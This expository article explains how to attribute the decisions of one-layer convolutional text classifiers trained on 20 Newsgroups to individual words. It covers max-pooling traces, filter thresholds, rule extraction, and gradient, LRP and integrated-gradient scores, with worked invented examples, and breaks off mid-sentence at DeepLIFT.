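# Explaining convolutional text classifiers trained on newsgroup posts, and checking whether the explained features drive the decision

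## The corpus, the network and what a faithful explanation is

Text classification sorts documents into fixed categories, such as spam and ordinary mail, or sport and politics. A machine-learning classifier adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels on a set of labelled documents, and then assigns categories to new ones. One kind of classifier, the convolutional neural network, slides small weight patterns along the text and records how strongly each stretch of words matches them. It outputs a category without an explanation, so researchers have devised methods that give each word a relevance score for its part in the decision. They often display the scores as a heatmap with the high-scoring words in colour.

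A heatmap is a claim about what happened inside the network, and it may be false even when the coloured words look right. Much of the early work testing such claims for text used one small network design and one collection of newsgroup posts.

### Twenty groups of Usenet posts

Usenet was a system of public discussion boards, or newsgroups, each with its own topic. The 20 Newsgroups corpus contains about 20,000 posts from twenty of these groups. In *Data*, a web page of research corpora, McCallum credits Ken Lang of Carnegie Mellon University with gathering them in the mid-1990s. People who use the corpus usually cite Lang's *NewsWeeder* (1995), which describes a program that learned to pick out the articles a reader would find interesting. *Working With Text Data*, a guide to the free machine-learning library scikit-learn, quotes the maintainers of the corpus website, who write that Lang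 "probably" collected the posts for that paper, although he does not explicitly mention the collection in it.

The University of California, Irvine distributed the corpus through its UCI KDD Archive. The archive's page, *20 Newsgroups* (1999), lists a thousand articles from each of the 20 groups. Five groups cover computing, four cover cars, motorcycles and sport, four cover science and technology, three cover politics, three cover religion or atheism, and one carries for-sale notices. According to *Wikipedia-based Semantic Interpretation for Natural Language Processing* (2014), the exact total is 19,997 because soc.religion.christian supplied only 997 posts.

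The label on a post is the name of the group that received it, so it records where the author sent the message, not anyone's judgement of its topic. About 4% of the messages went to more than one group, and others could have. *Wikipedia-based Semantic Interpretation for Natural Language Processing* points out that the groups for IBM and Macintosh hardware are close in scope, and that someone who posted to one may not have known of a similar group. Some of a classifier's "errors" are therefore reasonable readings of the post. In a four-group exercise in the scikit-learn guide, a linear classifier put 36 of 319 atheism posts under Christianity and only 11 under computer graphics.

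The corpus circulates in three versions, which Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, describes in its loading script. Most of the explanation work uses the by-date version, which sorts the posts by time and puts the first 60% in the training set and the rest in the test set. It leaves out cross-posts and five header lines that help identify the group (Xref, Newsgroups, Path, Followup-To and Date). This gives 11,314 training posts and 7,532 test posts. A split by time is a harder test than a random split, which would put messages from the same argument in both sets. Post lengths vary widely, with a standard deviation almost four times the mean, according to the figures in *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (2022).

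A typical post has up to four parts. The header comes first, with the sender's address, the subject line and sometimes the name of the sending machine, and it ends at the first blank line. Quoted text from earlier messages often follows, with a mark such as ">" at the start of each line and a line above it that names the person quoted. The body is the author's new text. The signature comes last and is a few lines with a name and perhaps an employer or a motto. scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features* includes a post about morality with replies nested several layers deep and somebody else's e-mail address above the quotation. Headers, quotations and signatures can all reveal the newsgroup by identifying who is writing, regardless of the message's topic.

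### From words to a class score

The network takes numbers as input, so the first step replaces each word with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The widely used word2vec embeddings are learned from unlabelled text by training a program to predict a word from the average of the lists for the words around it. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists. With $D$ numbers per word, a post of $L$ words becomes a $D \times L$ grid, where $x_{i,t}$ is the $i$-th number for the $t$-th word.

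Next come the filters. A filter is a learned weight pattern that slides over the text and gives a number to each n-gram, a run of $n$ consecutive words. A filter of width $H$ covers $H$ words at a time. For filter $j$, with weights $w$ and a constant $b_j$, the number at the n-gram that ends on word $t$ is

$$a_{j,t} = b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{D}\sum_{\tau=0}^{H-1} w_{i,j,\tau}\,x_{i,t-\tau}.$$

The filter multiplies every number in the n-gram's embeddings by its own weight and adds up the products. Since the weights do not depend on $t$, the same phrase gets the same number wherever it stands. A step known as ReLU (rectified linear unit) then turns negative results into zero:

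$$h_{j,t} = \max(0,\,a_{j,t}).$$

Global max-pooling keeps, for each filter, only its highest value in the whole document:

$$p_j = \max_t h_{j,t}.$$

However long the post was, what remains is one number per filter. A final linear layer weighs those numbers separately for each class $k$ and adds a constant $c_k$:

$$s_k = c_k + \sum_{j=1}^{F} v_{jk}\,p_j.$$

Here $F$ is the number of filters and $v_{jk}$ is the learned weight from filter $j$ to class $k$. The result $s_k$ is the score for class $k$, often called a logit. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

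In an example with invented numbers, a filter of width two processes the post "the shuttle reached orbit". It gives −0.4 to "the shuttle", 1.1 to "shuttle reached" and 2.3 to "reached orbit". ReLU changes −0.4 to zero, and max-pooling keeps only 2.3. If the filter's weight for sci.space is 0.5, it adds 1.15 to the sci.space score. If its weight for rec.autos is −0.2, it subtracts 0.46 from the rec.autos score. Every other filter adds to or subtracts from the class scores in the same way.

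A further formula, the softmax, converts the scores to probabilities:

$$P_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{k'} e^{s_{k'}}}.$$

Softmax leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged, but it makes each class's probability depend on the scores of all the classes. The probability of sci.space can fall because the score for sci.med rose, even if the evidence for sci.space stayed the same. Explanations of this network therefore usually start from the class score.

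### The 2016 models

*Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) trained such a network on the by-date corpus, following a design that Kim had proposed for sentences two years earlier. Later that year, *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) compared three versions with different filter widths and a much simpler classifier. All three networks used pretrained 300-dimensional word2vec embeddings, which stayed fixed while the filters and final layer were trained on the newsgroup posts.

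The simpler classifier was a linear support vector machine on a "bag of words", which ignores word order. Each of the 70,631 words in its vocabulary gets a value that rises with the word's frequency in the post and falls with the number of posts that contain it. The class score is a weighted sum of those values.

| Model in Arras and colleagues | Words per filter | Filters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
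| CNN1 | 1 | 600 | 79.79% |
| CNN2 | 2 | 800 | 80.19% |
| CNN3 | 3 | 600 | 79.75% |
| Linear bag-of-words classifier | none | none | 80.10% |

The differences in accuracy are too small to mean much. CNN2 beat the linear classifier by about seven posts out of 7,532, and the standard error of an accuracy near 80% on a test set of that size is roughly half a percentage point. Arras and colleagues cite a better published result, 83.0%, but they stopped tuning once the networks worked well enough for a study of explanations.

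Arras and colleagues attribute the tie to the task. Different topics use sufficiently different vocabularies that a weighted sum over words can separate them, and earlier research had found that convolutional networks outperformed such linear classifiers only on datasets of millions of documents. CNN1, whose filters cover single words, does as well as the others, which fits that account. These accuracies show that single words are enough for the task, but not whether CNN2 also relies on them.

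Their preparation of the text affects how the word scores should be read. They removed the header by cutting each post at its first blank line, then split the rest into tokens (words and word-like units). They kept only tokens that contained at least one letter and nothing besides letters, hyphens, dots and apostrophes, which removed numbers and punctuation. They did not remove common words such as "the" or strip word endings. To simplify training, they kept only the first 400 tokens of each post, and they represented words without a word2vec embedding as zeros. They left in quotations and signatures, so the network's input could still include the names of frequent posters.

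Text classification in 2026 mostly uses larger models. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for classification without task-specific training, covers embedding models, rerankers, instruction-tuned language models and cross-encoders, which process the text and a candidate label together. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that, where labelled examples exist, fine-tuned BERT-family encoders match and often beat prompted language models at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. The one-layer network is still a useful test case because a person can follow its computation exactly. In CNN2, each class score is a constant plus at most 800 terms, and each nonzero term can be traced to a two-word phrase in the post.

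### Faithful and plausible explanations

Because we can follow the network's computation, we can define what makes an explanation of it correct. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning process. People tend to conflate the two when they call an explanation good. For the network above, "reasoning process" can literally mean the multiplications, additions and maxima that turn a post into a class score.

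An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. A second program, trained on explanations written by humans, could write a justification for each of the classifier's decisions. The justifications may read very well, but nothing ties them to what the classifier computed. Jacovi and Goldberg think that being plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination when much depends on the decision. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons for it, and assumes the model based its prediction on them.

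They conclude that a test of an explanation's faithfulness should not use people's opinions of the explanation. Anyone who could tell by looking at a heatmap that it was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the heatmap. They also rule out human-provided correct answers, since an explanation of a wrong prediction should show what produced it, even if the explanation looks silly.

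That leaves the problem of what to test against, and Jacovi and Goldberg find the existing tests resting on three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently then counts as unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar, so the explanations should be similar as well.
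- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and the parts contribute independently. This is what allows a tester to erase the top-scoring words and expect the decision to change.

They do not necessarily endorse the assumption of independence, and the one-layer network violates it. If a tester deletes the phrase that gives a filter its maximum activation, the phrase with the next-highest activation replaces it, so the effect of the deletion depends on what else the post contains. A word's "contribution" is therefore not a single well-defined quantity, even in a network this small.

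Any explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always disagree on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to search for such counter-examples, and would prefer that researchers measure how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Faithfulness can vary without any visible sign. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added a fairness penalty when training LegalBERT, a BERT model for legal text, on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Classification performance did not change, but in all five training runs the top-scoring words alone became less able to reproduce the model's prediction.

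A word with a high relevance score raises three questions: whether the word goes with the label in the data, whether the model uses it, and whether a person would accept it as a reason. Counting words in the corpus answers the first without any model, and asking people answers the third. Finding out whether the model uses the word requires tracing the model's computation, or changing the word and seeing what happens to the output.

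These answers can differ for the same word. In the training posts of Arras and colleagues, the name "henry" occurs 201 times, 79.1% of them in sci.space. The linear classifier uses the name, which ranks thirteenth among its most relevant words for that group, and because the classifier computes a plain weighted sum, each word's contribution is known exactly. Yet hardly anyone would accept "henry" as a reason for calling a post a post about space. The word "weightlessness" never occurs in the training posts, so those posts hold no association between it and any label, and the linear classifier has no entry for it. CNN2 can still respond to it because word2vec supplies an embedding learned from other text, and Arras and colleagues report that the network's heatmap gives it relevance for sci.space. Any reader would find that plausible, but its plausibility is not evidence that the word affected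 the score.

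## Tracing a decision through filters and max-pooling

Global max-pooling keeps the value of only one n-gram per filter, so anyone with access to the weights can trace the score for sci.space back to the phrases that produced it.

### From the score back to the words

Call the n-gram with the highest value for filter $j$ its winner, and let $t_j$ be the position of the winner's last word. Each word in the winner meets its own slice of the filter's weights, so its part of the value is

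$$q_{j,\tau} = \sum_{i=1}^{D} w_{i,j,\tau}\,x_{i,t_j-\tau},$$

where $\tau=0$ stands for the last word, $\tau=1$ for the word before it, and so on. If the winner's value is positive, then $p_j = b_j + \sum_\tau q_{j,\tau}$. Otherwise the filter drops out. Putting this into the formula for the class score gives

$$s_k = c_k + \sum_{j:\,p_j>0} v_{jk}\Big(b_j + \sum_{\tau=0}^{H-1} q_{j,\tau}\Big).$$

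A word's total contribution to the score is the sum of $v_{jk}\,q_{j,\tau}$ over every filter and position where the word appears in an n-gram that max-pooling selects. The constants $b_j$ and $c_k$ are not attributed to any word. A filter adds the same $b_j$ to every n-gram, so $b_j$ changes the score but not which n-gram is selected.

Max-pooling can select the same n-gram in several filters. In *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020) add up the contributions of those filters, so that an important phrase doesn't look like several minor ones.

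A decision also depends on the competing classes. For two classes $k$ and $m$, the margin between them is

$$s_k - s_m = c_k - c_m + \sum_{j}(v_{jk}-v_{jm})\,p_j,$$

and the same tracing works on it. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze use a variant that takes an n-gram's contribution to the predicted class and subtracts its average contribution to the others. In their example, a review fragment that the model called positive, "great" added 0.0822 to the positive class and "great pocket pc" only 0.0789. The longer phrase took more away from the negative class, however, so it came out ahead, at 0.192 against 0.179. With two classes this is the margin. With twenty newsgroups the average runs over nineteen rivals, and in a close call between the IBM and Macintosh hardware groups it would mostly reflect groups that were never in contention. The pairwise margin is the better choice there.

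This assumes a single linear layer after the pooling. If there are hidden layers between the pooling and the output, a pooled value no longer has one fixed weight for each class. *Self-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2021) handles that case with local linear models. A ReLU network behaves as a weighted sum near any given input, although the weights change from one region to the next.

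### Deleting the winner

The trace shows exactly how the network computed the score for the post as written. But a word's contribution to that score can differ from how much the score would fall if the word were deleted, because max-pooling would replace the lost maximum with the filter's next-highest activation. A network with two filters can show this difference.

In this example with invented numbers, two filters with no bias terms each cover one word at a time in the post "henry wrote about sickness in orbit". Filter A gives "orbit" 3 and "henry" 2, filter B gives "sickness" 2, and every other value is 0. Max-pooling keeps the highest value from each filter, 3 from A and 2 from B. The score for sci.space is A's pooled value minus half of B's, or 3 − 1 = 2.

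| Words deleted | Filter A | Filter B | sci.space score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3, from "orbit" | 2, from "sickness" | 2 |
| "orbit" | 2, from "henry" | 2, from "sickness" | 1 |
| "henry" | 3, from "orbit" | 2, from "sickness" | 2 |
| "orbit" and "henry" | 0 | 2, from "sickness" | −1 |

The trace assigns 3 to "orbit", −1 to "sickness" and 0 to "henry". Deleting "orbit" lowers the score by only 1, because "henry" takes its place. Deleting "henry" alone changes nothing, but deleting it after "orbit" lowers the score by another 2, for a total of 3. Relevance methods differ in how they divide the credit between the two words.

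In general, deleting a word $w$ changes the class score by

$$\Delta s_k = -\sum_j v_{jk}\,\big(p_j - p_j^{-w}\big),$$

where $p_j^{-w}$ is the filter's highest value in the post without $w$. What matters is the distance to the runner-up. Posts repeat their topic words, and if "orbit" occurs twice, deleting one occurrence has no effect at all in this network, however large the filter's weight. Filters that cover two or more words bring a further complication, since taking a word out makes neighbours of the words on either side and so creates new n-grams.

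### Deliberate and accidental winners

Max-pooling keeps each filter's highest-scoring phrase in every post, even if that score is low. In CNN2, the two-word network of Arras and colleagues, a full trace can include hundreds of phrases, many of them presumably low-scoring. In *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) tried to separate the phrases that matter from the rest. They call a selected phrase deliberate if its filter gave it a high score, and accidental if its score was low and it was selected only because nothing else in the text scored higher.

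They used sentiment analysis to classify reviews as positive or negative in three datasets: MR (about 10,000 short snippets from film reviews), Elec (225,000 Amazon reviews of electronics) and Yelp (598,000 reviews of businesses). The networks had the same basic design as the newsgroup ones but were much smaller, with 10 or 50 filters, widths of two, three and four words, and 50-dimensional embeddings that they continued to adjust during training.

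To draw the line between deliberate and accidental, they first assign each filter to the class for which it has the largest weight, $k_j = \arg\max_k v_{jk}$. They then run the network on many texts and record two things for each text $d$: the filter's pooled value $p_j^{d}$ and the class $\hat{k}^{d}$ that the network predicted. For a candidate threshold $\theta$, the purity is the share of texts at or above the threshold in which the prediction agrees with the filter's class:

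$$\text{purity}(j,\theta) = \frac{\big|\{d : p_j^{d} \ge \theta \ \text{and}\ \hat{k}^{d} = k_j\}\big|}{\big|\{d : p_j^{d} \ge \theta\}\big|}.$$

The filter's threshold is the lowest value at which purity reaches a chosen level, and 0.75 worked well in their experiments. Suppose a filter for the positive class has pooled values of 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in five reviews, and the network classifies the second, fourth and fifth as positive. A threshold of 0.5 keeps all five values, for a purity of 0.6. A threshold of 1 keeps four, three of which come from reviews classified as positive, so purity reaches 0.75 and the threshold is set at 1. The winner with a value of 0.5 then counts as accidental and the other four as deliberate, including the one with a value of 2, even though the network classified that review as negative.

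So far, the procedure only measures which values accompany which predictions. Jacovi and colleagues then intervened by replacing ReLU with a function that sets every pooled value below its filter's threshold to zero, and measured accuracy again. With purity at 0.75, this discarded roughly 44% of the pooled values on MR, and accuracy rose slightly. They report similar results on Elec. One filter lost 99.99% of its values without any loss of accuracy, so it was evidently unnecessary.

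The thresholds shorten explanations. One demonstration used a network with only ten filters, six of them for the negative class. On a favourable review of a product that "fits perfectly", max-pooling still selected a fragment for each negative filter, such as "looking and offers". Listing every selected fragment would present these as evidence against the product. Their scores fall below the filters' thresholds, so the shortened explanation omits them.

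### One filter, several kinds of phrase

Jacovi and colleagues argue against naming a filter, for example "the praise filter", after reading its top few phrases. They base this on the scores for each word position. In their Elec network, one filter's best phrase from real text is "still working perfect", which scores 6.42, the sum of 1.58, 1.22 and 3.62 for its three words. If each position can take any word in the vocabulary, the best combination is "saves delight invaluable", which scores 9.0 but is not a phrase anyone would write. Averaged over all the filters, the best n-gram from real text scores 30% lower than the best possible one.

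Part of the gap comes from words whose scores had no effect during training. The word "crt" scores 2.1 in the first position of that filter. If "crt" rarely comes before other high-scoring words, phrases containing it seldom produce the maximum, so training would have done little to correct its score. Listing the best words for each position of a filter will pick up such noise. Jacovi and colleagues also note that inserting strange word combinations into a text could push filters far beyond their usual range and perhaps cause a wrong classification, though they did not try it.

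They examined two further explanations. The first is that a single filter responds to several families of phrases, each scoring high in different positions. They took the n-grams above a filter's threshold and grouped them by their scores at each position, using an algorithm that does not need the number of groups in advance. The n-grams for one Yelp filter split into two groups. The larger group, with 83% of the n-grams, contains phrases like "was super intriguing" and "am so grateful", whose scores rise from the first word to the third. The other 17% are phrases like "go wrong when", which score high on the first two words and almost zero on the third.

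A filter for positive reviews can respond to "go wrong" because in the Yelp data the phrase nearly always follows a negation, as in "can't go wrong". The three-word window "go wrong when" cuts the negation off. The trace would correctly show that these words raised the positive score, but a reader would probably take that for a mistake.

The second explanation is suppression, where a filter position rules out certain words. Jacovi and colleagues searched for low-scoring n-grams that differ by one word from a high-scoring one. In one Elec filter, "is surprisingly good" scores 9.42. Replacing "surprisingly" with "not" lowers the score to 1.7, because "not" scores −3.4 in that position while "is" and "good" still score 2.3 and 2.8. To distinguish suppression from the mere lack of a strong word, they leave out the negative word scores and check whether the rest would pass the threshold.

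The trace can miss a word that affects the decision by suppressing an n-gram's score. Jacovi and colleagues write that n-grams which win no maximum do not influence the decision. Such n-grams add nothing to the final sum, but if "is not good" wins nothing in a review, "not" may appear nowhere in the trace and still have kept the positive score down. Setting the embedding of "not" to zero would raise the phrase's score from 1.7 to 5.1, and the phrase might well win. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze make the same assumption when they compare their method with LIME, which scores words by altering the text and observing how the output changes. In one sentence, LIME gave the word "can" a small score although no filter had selected it, and they took the lack of selection as proof that "can" had no impact. LIME's score could have been right, since removing a word that never won can still change which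 n-gram wins.

Other researchers have also found filters that don't fit a single label. Gong and Ji (2018), in *What Does a TextCNN Learn?*, trained a two-layer network on TREC, a set of questions sorted by the kind of answer they need, such as a person, a place or a number. They gave a filter a class label only if its top three n-grams all came from questions of that class. In the first layer, 95 of 192 filters failed this test. Some responded to grammatical patterns, such as an article followed by an adjective and a noun. One responded to both "How many soldiers" and "Who lives at", which belong to different classes. Three n-grams per filter is little evidence for a label, and a longer list would presumably have left more filters without one.

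### Weighing the thresholds

Jacovi and colleagues chose their thresholds by correlation, and the case for ignoring accidental winners depends on the experiment that followed. Because that experiment measured accuracy over a whole dataset, it cannot show that a discarded value was irrelevant to a particular decision, and the result suggests that some were relevant. If accuracy rose, the network must have changed its answer on at least a few reviews, which means the discarded values had been decisive for those reviews.

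Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze raise a similar objection, that accidental n-grams still influence the classifier. This follows from the formula for the class score, in which any positive pooled value with a nonzero weight changes the score, even if its n-gram was selected by accident. A threshold also keeps a filter's highest values, so the discarded 44% were the smaller ones and probably contributed much less than 44% of the score. Dropping them is a sensible way to shorten an explanation when the margin is wide, but when it is narrow, many small terms together can change the result, so the explanation should include them.

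Extending the method from reviews to newsgroups is harder to justify. With two balanced classes, a filter unrelated to the decision agrees with it about half the time, so a purity of 0.75 is a moderate threshold. With twenty groups of equal size, the same filter would agree about one time in twenty. A filter that responded to political vocabulary in general might strongly support all three politics groups but never reach 0.75 for any one of them, and the procedure would discard its values as accidental. Jacovi and colleagues note that adding filters weakens the tie between each filter's class and the decision, so the right purity level depends on the model and the data. CNN2 has 16 times as many filters as their larger setting. In the notes to their published code, they add that they have not tested it extensively on more than two classes and that it does not include the search for suppressed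 phrases.

Negation also matters less for topics than for opinions, because a post that says a mission did not reach orbit is still about space. Suppression could serve a different purpose in the newsgroup network, such as keeping "hard drive" from activating a filter for cars, but the sentiment results don't show how often that happens.

Some later methods test one decision at a time. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze switch off an n-gram by setting every filter that selected it to zero. They call a set of supporting n-grams sufficient if the prediction stays the same when all the other supporting n-grams are off, and a single n-gram necessary if switching it off alone changes the prediction. For "How far is it from Denver to Aspen?", "far is" and "how far is" were sufficient for the network to predict a numeric answer. For "How tall is the building?", "how tall" was sufficient but no single n-gram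 was necessary, so the network could reach the same prediction in more than one way.

Switching off a filter is a stronger intervention than deleting a word. In the invented example, suppose the best rival class has a score of 0. Setting filter A to zero lowers the sci.space score to −1 and changes the prediction, which makes "orbit" necessary by this definition. But deleting "orbit" from the post leaves the score at 1 and the prediction unchanged, so the filter is necessary to the decision and the word is not. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze did edit the text in one case. Their sentiment network classified "Not frightening in the least and very realistic" as negative, with "not" as the necessary feature. Removing the word changed the prediction to positive, which is direct evidence about the word that the filter test alone could not provide.

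*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) lets people repair a model by switching off filters. Mixed families are a problem here too, because a filter that detects one useful and one harmful pattern is difficult to disable.

### Turning filters into rules

If filters detected specific phrases, a list of rules should be able to replace the network and give the same results. Libovický (2019), in *Neural Networks as Explicit Word-Based Rules*, tried this on IMDB film reviews. He took the words with the highest values for each position in each filter, treated each filter as a yes-or-no test for those words, and decided the result by a vote between the positive and negative answers.

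With one-word filters, the rules reached 83.0% accuracy and the network 83.4%. With filters one to five words wide, the network improved to 87.8% and the best rules fell to 82.0%. The abstract claims that the rules recover the original performance, which is true only for the one-word filters. A linear classifier that Libovický trained on the yes-or-no features did better than the rules, with about 86% accuracy whichever filters were used. But it is a new model with its own weights, and with one-word filters it beat the network it was meant to explain by almost three points.

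The failure on wider filters fits what Jacovi and colleagues found. Libovický assembled phrases from the best words for each position, most of which do not occur together in real text. His rules also ignore how strongly a phrase activates a filter. The rules may work better for newsgroups, since single words are enough for the task and CNN1 has only one-word filters. One would still need to check that the rules and the network assign the same class to each post, because two classifiers can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes.

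*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) ties the rules more closely to the network by training decision trees to predict the network's output class from the pooled values. An n-gram that passes the threshold at a branch of the tree then counts as evidence for or against that class. The trees set their thresholds jointly, whereas the purity method sets each one separately, but the trees still only imitate the network's outputs.

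Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks*, compared filters with known causes, which is rarely possible. They trained a network on 28,386 posts about COVID from the Chinese platform Weibo to predict whether a commercial filtering service would flag a post with certainty. The service flags a post with certainty only when it contains a blacklisted phrase, and it returns that phrase. Training penalised filters for duplicating one another. From the top phrases for each filter, the researchers could identify at least five of the most commonly censored phrases, against three for a linear model on n-grams. People still had to match phrases to filters. The network also used embeddings from a BERT model, in which the numbers for a word depend on the words around it. A winning n-gram can therefore carry information from outside its own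 window, so the division into word positions no longer isolates the words. Ayers and colleagues recommend treating what the filters reveal as candidates for a controlled experiment.

More recent work on rules mostly covers other kinds of network. A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), describes NeSyFOLD, which converts the activity of each filter in an image network to a one or a zero and learns logical rules from the results. It sets each threshold from the mean and spread of the filter's activity, without using the prediction. People find the rules much harder to understand as the list grows. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) extracts rules from transformers, the networks used in current language models.

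*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026) sets a more demanding standard. It looks for neurons in a language model, along with a readable rule for when each one matters. Disabling a neuron should change the model's behaviour on inputs that match its rule and leave it unchanged on other inputs. This test would be easy to apply to the one-layer newsgroup network. If the rule for a filter is "the post mentions orbits", switching the filter off should lower the sci.space score on posts that mention orbits and hardly move it on the others. Filter A in the example would fail this test on any post that contains "henry" but not "orbit".

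## Computing a score for each word

Tracing a score by hand works on the newsgroup network because it has only one layer of filters. Deeper networks need methods that a program can apply to any model. Some work back from the class score through the network's weights, while others alter the text and record how the output changes. On the one-layer network, each method's formula simplifies enough for a person to check it against the trace. In the invented post "henry wrote about sickness in orbit", the trace assigned 3 to "orbit", −1 to "sickness" and 0 to "henry", which add up to the sci.space score of 2.

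### Gradients, squared and multiplied

The gradient of a class score with respect to an input number is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly. Training a network already requires gradients, so standard software can compute them for every number in every embedding with one backward pass.

Sensitivity analysis squares these rates and adds them up for each word:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x_{i,t}}\right)^2.$$

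Arras and colleagues used it as a point of comparison for LRP. In their network, only the words in winning n-grams have a gradient other than zero. Take a word that stands in position $\tau$ of the winner for filter $j$ and wins nothing else. Its gradient is $v_{jk}\,w_{i,j,\tau}$, so

$$R_t = v_{jk}^2\sum_{i=1}^{D} w_{i,j,\tau}^2.$$

The score no longer includes the word's own embedding, so any word that wins the filter in that position gets the same score, however strongly the filter responded. In a post without "orbit", "henry" would win filter A with a value of 2 and get the same score that "orbit" gets here with a value of 3.

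Squaring also removes the sign of the class weight, so a word that lowers the score looks like one that raises it. If filters A and B both have weights of length 1, "orbit" gets 1, "sickness" 0.25 and "henry" 0, and a reader can't tell from these values that "sickness" counts against sci.space. A word that wins several filters gets the squared length of their combined weights, which depends on which filters it won but still has no sign. In the linear bag-of-words classifier, sensitivity analysis gives each word its squared weight, which is the same in every post however often the word occurs.

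Multiplying each rate by the input number itself, without squaring, repairs both faults:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=1}^{D} x_{i,t}\,\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x_{i,t}}.$$

For the same word, gradient times input equals $v_{jk}\,q_{j,\tau}$, the word's contribution in the trace. It therefore gives 3, −1 and 0 in the example, and computing it requires one backward pass.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

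LRP passes the class score back through the network and divides it at each layer in proportion to each input's contribution. The chosen class starts with its own score and every other class with zero. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, use this rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j R_j\,\frac{a_i\,w_{ij}}{a'_j \pm \epsilon}.$$

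Here $R_j$ is the relevance that unit $j$ has received, $a_i$ is the value of its input $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them, and $a'_j$ is the unit's total before ReLU, including its constant. The stabiliser $\epsilon$ has the same sign as that total and keeps the result of the division from becoming very large when the total is close to zero. Poerner and colleagues set it to 0.001, and Arras and colleagues set it to 0.01.

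Max-pooling needs its own rule because it selects one value instead of summing values. Arras and colleagues pass all of a filter's relevance to the position with the highest value. This winner-take-all rule is why "henry" gets no relevance and why the heatmaps are sparse.

If the stabiliser shrinks to zero, LRP turns into gradient times input. Filter $j$ contributed $v_{jk}\,p_j$ to the class score $s_k$, so its share is

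$$\frac{v_{jk}\,p_j}{s_k}\,s_k = v_{jk}\,p_j.$$

Max-pooling hands this whole amount to the winner. ReLU left the winner's positive value as it was, so the total before ReLU is also $p_j$. The word in position $\tau$ contributed $q_{j,\tau}$ of that total and gets

$$\frac{q_{j,\tau}}{p_j}\,v_{jk}\,p_j = v_{jk}\,q_{j,\tau}.$$

The filter's value cancels, leaving the contribution from the trace. This cancellation depends on ReLU. A curved function, such as those inside recurrent networks, changes the value passing through it, and LRP and gradient times input then give different scores. Poerner and colleagues, who credit the equivalence under ReLU to Kindermans and colleagues (2016), ran three tests of whether a convolutional network's top-scoring word came from the right place. As expected, the two methods had the same accuracy to two decimals in each test (0.86, 0.89 and 0.79).

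The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states this equivalence only for networks without constants. Under Poerner and colleagues' rule, it also holds for networks with constants, because the rule, like gradient times input, leaves each constant's share of the class score unassigned. The word scores then add up to the class score minus that share. Arras and colleagues instead spread each filter's constant evenly over the numbers in its winning n-gram, so the word scores add up to the full class score. If we leave the class constant aside, a two-word filter with a constant of 1 gives each word in its winning n-gram an extra $v_{jk}/2$, regardless of what the words are.

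A stabiliser of 0.01 hardly matters, as "orbit" would get 2.98 with Poerner and colleagues' rule. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses much larger values in experiments on an image network, setting it to 0.5 when tuning LRP to locate objects and to 2 when tuning it for faithfulness. In the newsgroup example, a value of 2 would cut "orbit" to 0.9 and "sickness" to −0.25, because the division shrinks the contributions of weakly active filters the most.

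### Comparing the post with a blank one

The gradient describes only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. Sarpong and Commey illustrate the problem with the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, but the curve has flattened by then and the gradient at 1 is only 0.034. Multiplying the gradient by the input would therefore make $x$ look nearly irrelevant.

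Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=1}^{D}(x_{i,t}-x'_{i,t})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s_k\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{i,t}}\,d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients gives 0.993 in the one-variable example. In general, the word scores add up to the difference between the post's class score and the baseline's. A program replaces the integral with a sum over steps, typically 20 to 300, each requiring a backward pass. Poerner and colleagues used 50 steps and a baseline of all-zero embeddings. The network of Arras and colleagues represents unknown words as zeros, so for that network this baseline is roughly a post of the same length containing only unknown words.

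In the newsgroup network, when the path starts from a zero baseline, multiplying every embedding by $\alpha$ also multiplies each n-gram's weighted sum by $\alpha$. The filter then adds the same constant to each sum, so the same n-gram has the highest value along the whole path. Only ReLU can change how the network behaves along the path, by keeping the output of a filter with a negative constant at zero for the first part.

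Suppose a filter has a constant of −1, a class weight of 1, and a winner whose two words contribute 2 each, so its value is 3. The constant keeps the filter off for the first quarter of the path, so integrated gradients gives each word three quarters of 2, or 1.5, for a total of 3. Gradient times input gives each word 2, for a total of 4, which is more than the filter's value. Filters A and B have no constants, so "orbit" still gets 3, "sickness" −1 and "henry" 0.

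DeepLIFT runs the network on the post and on the baseline, and then passes the difference between the two class scores back. Its rule is that of LRP with differences in place of values:

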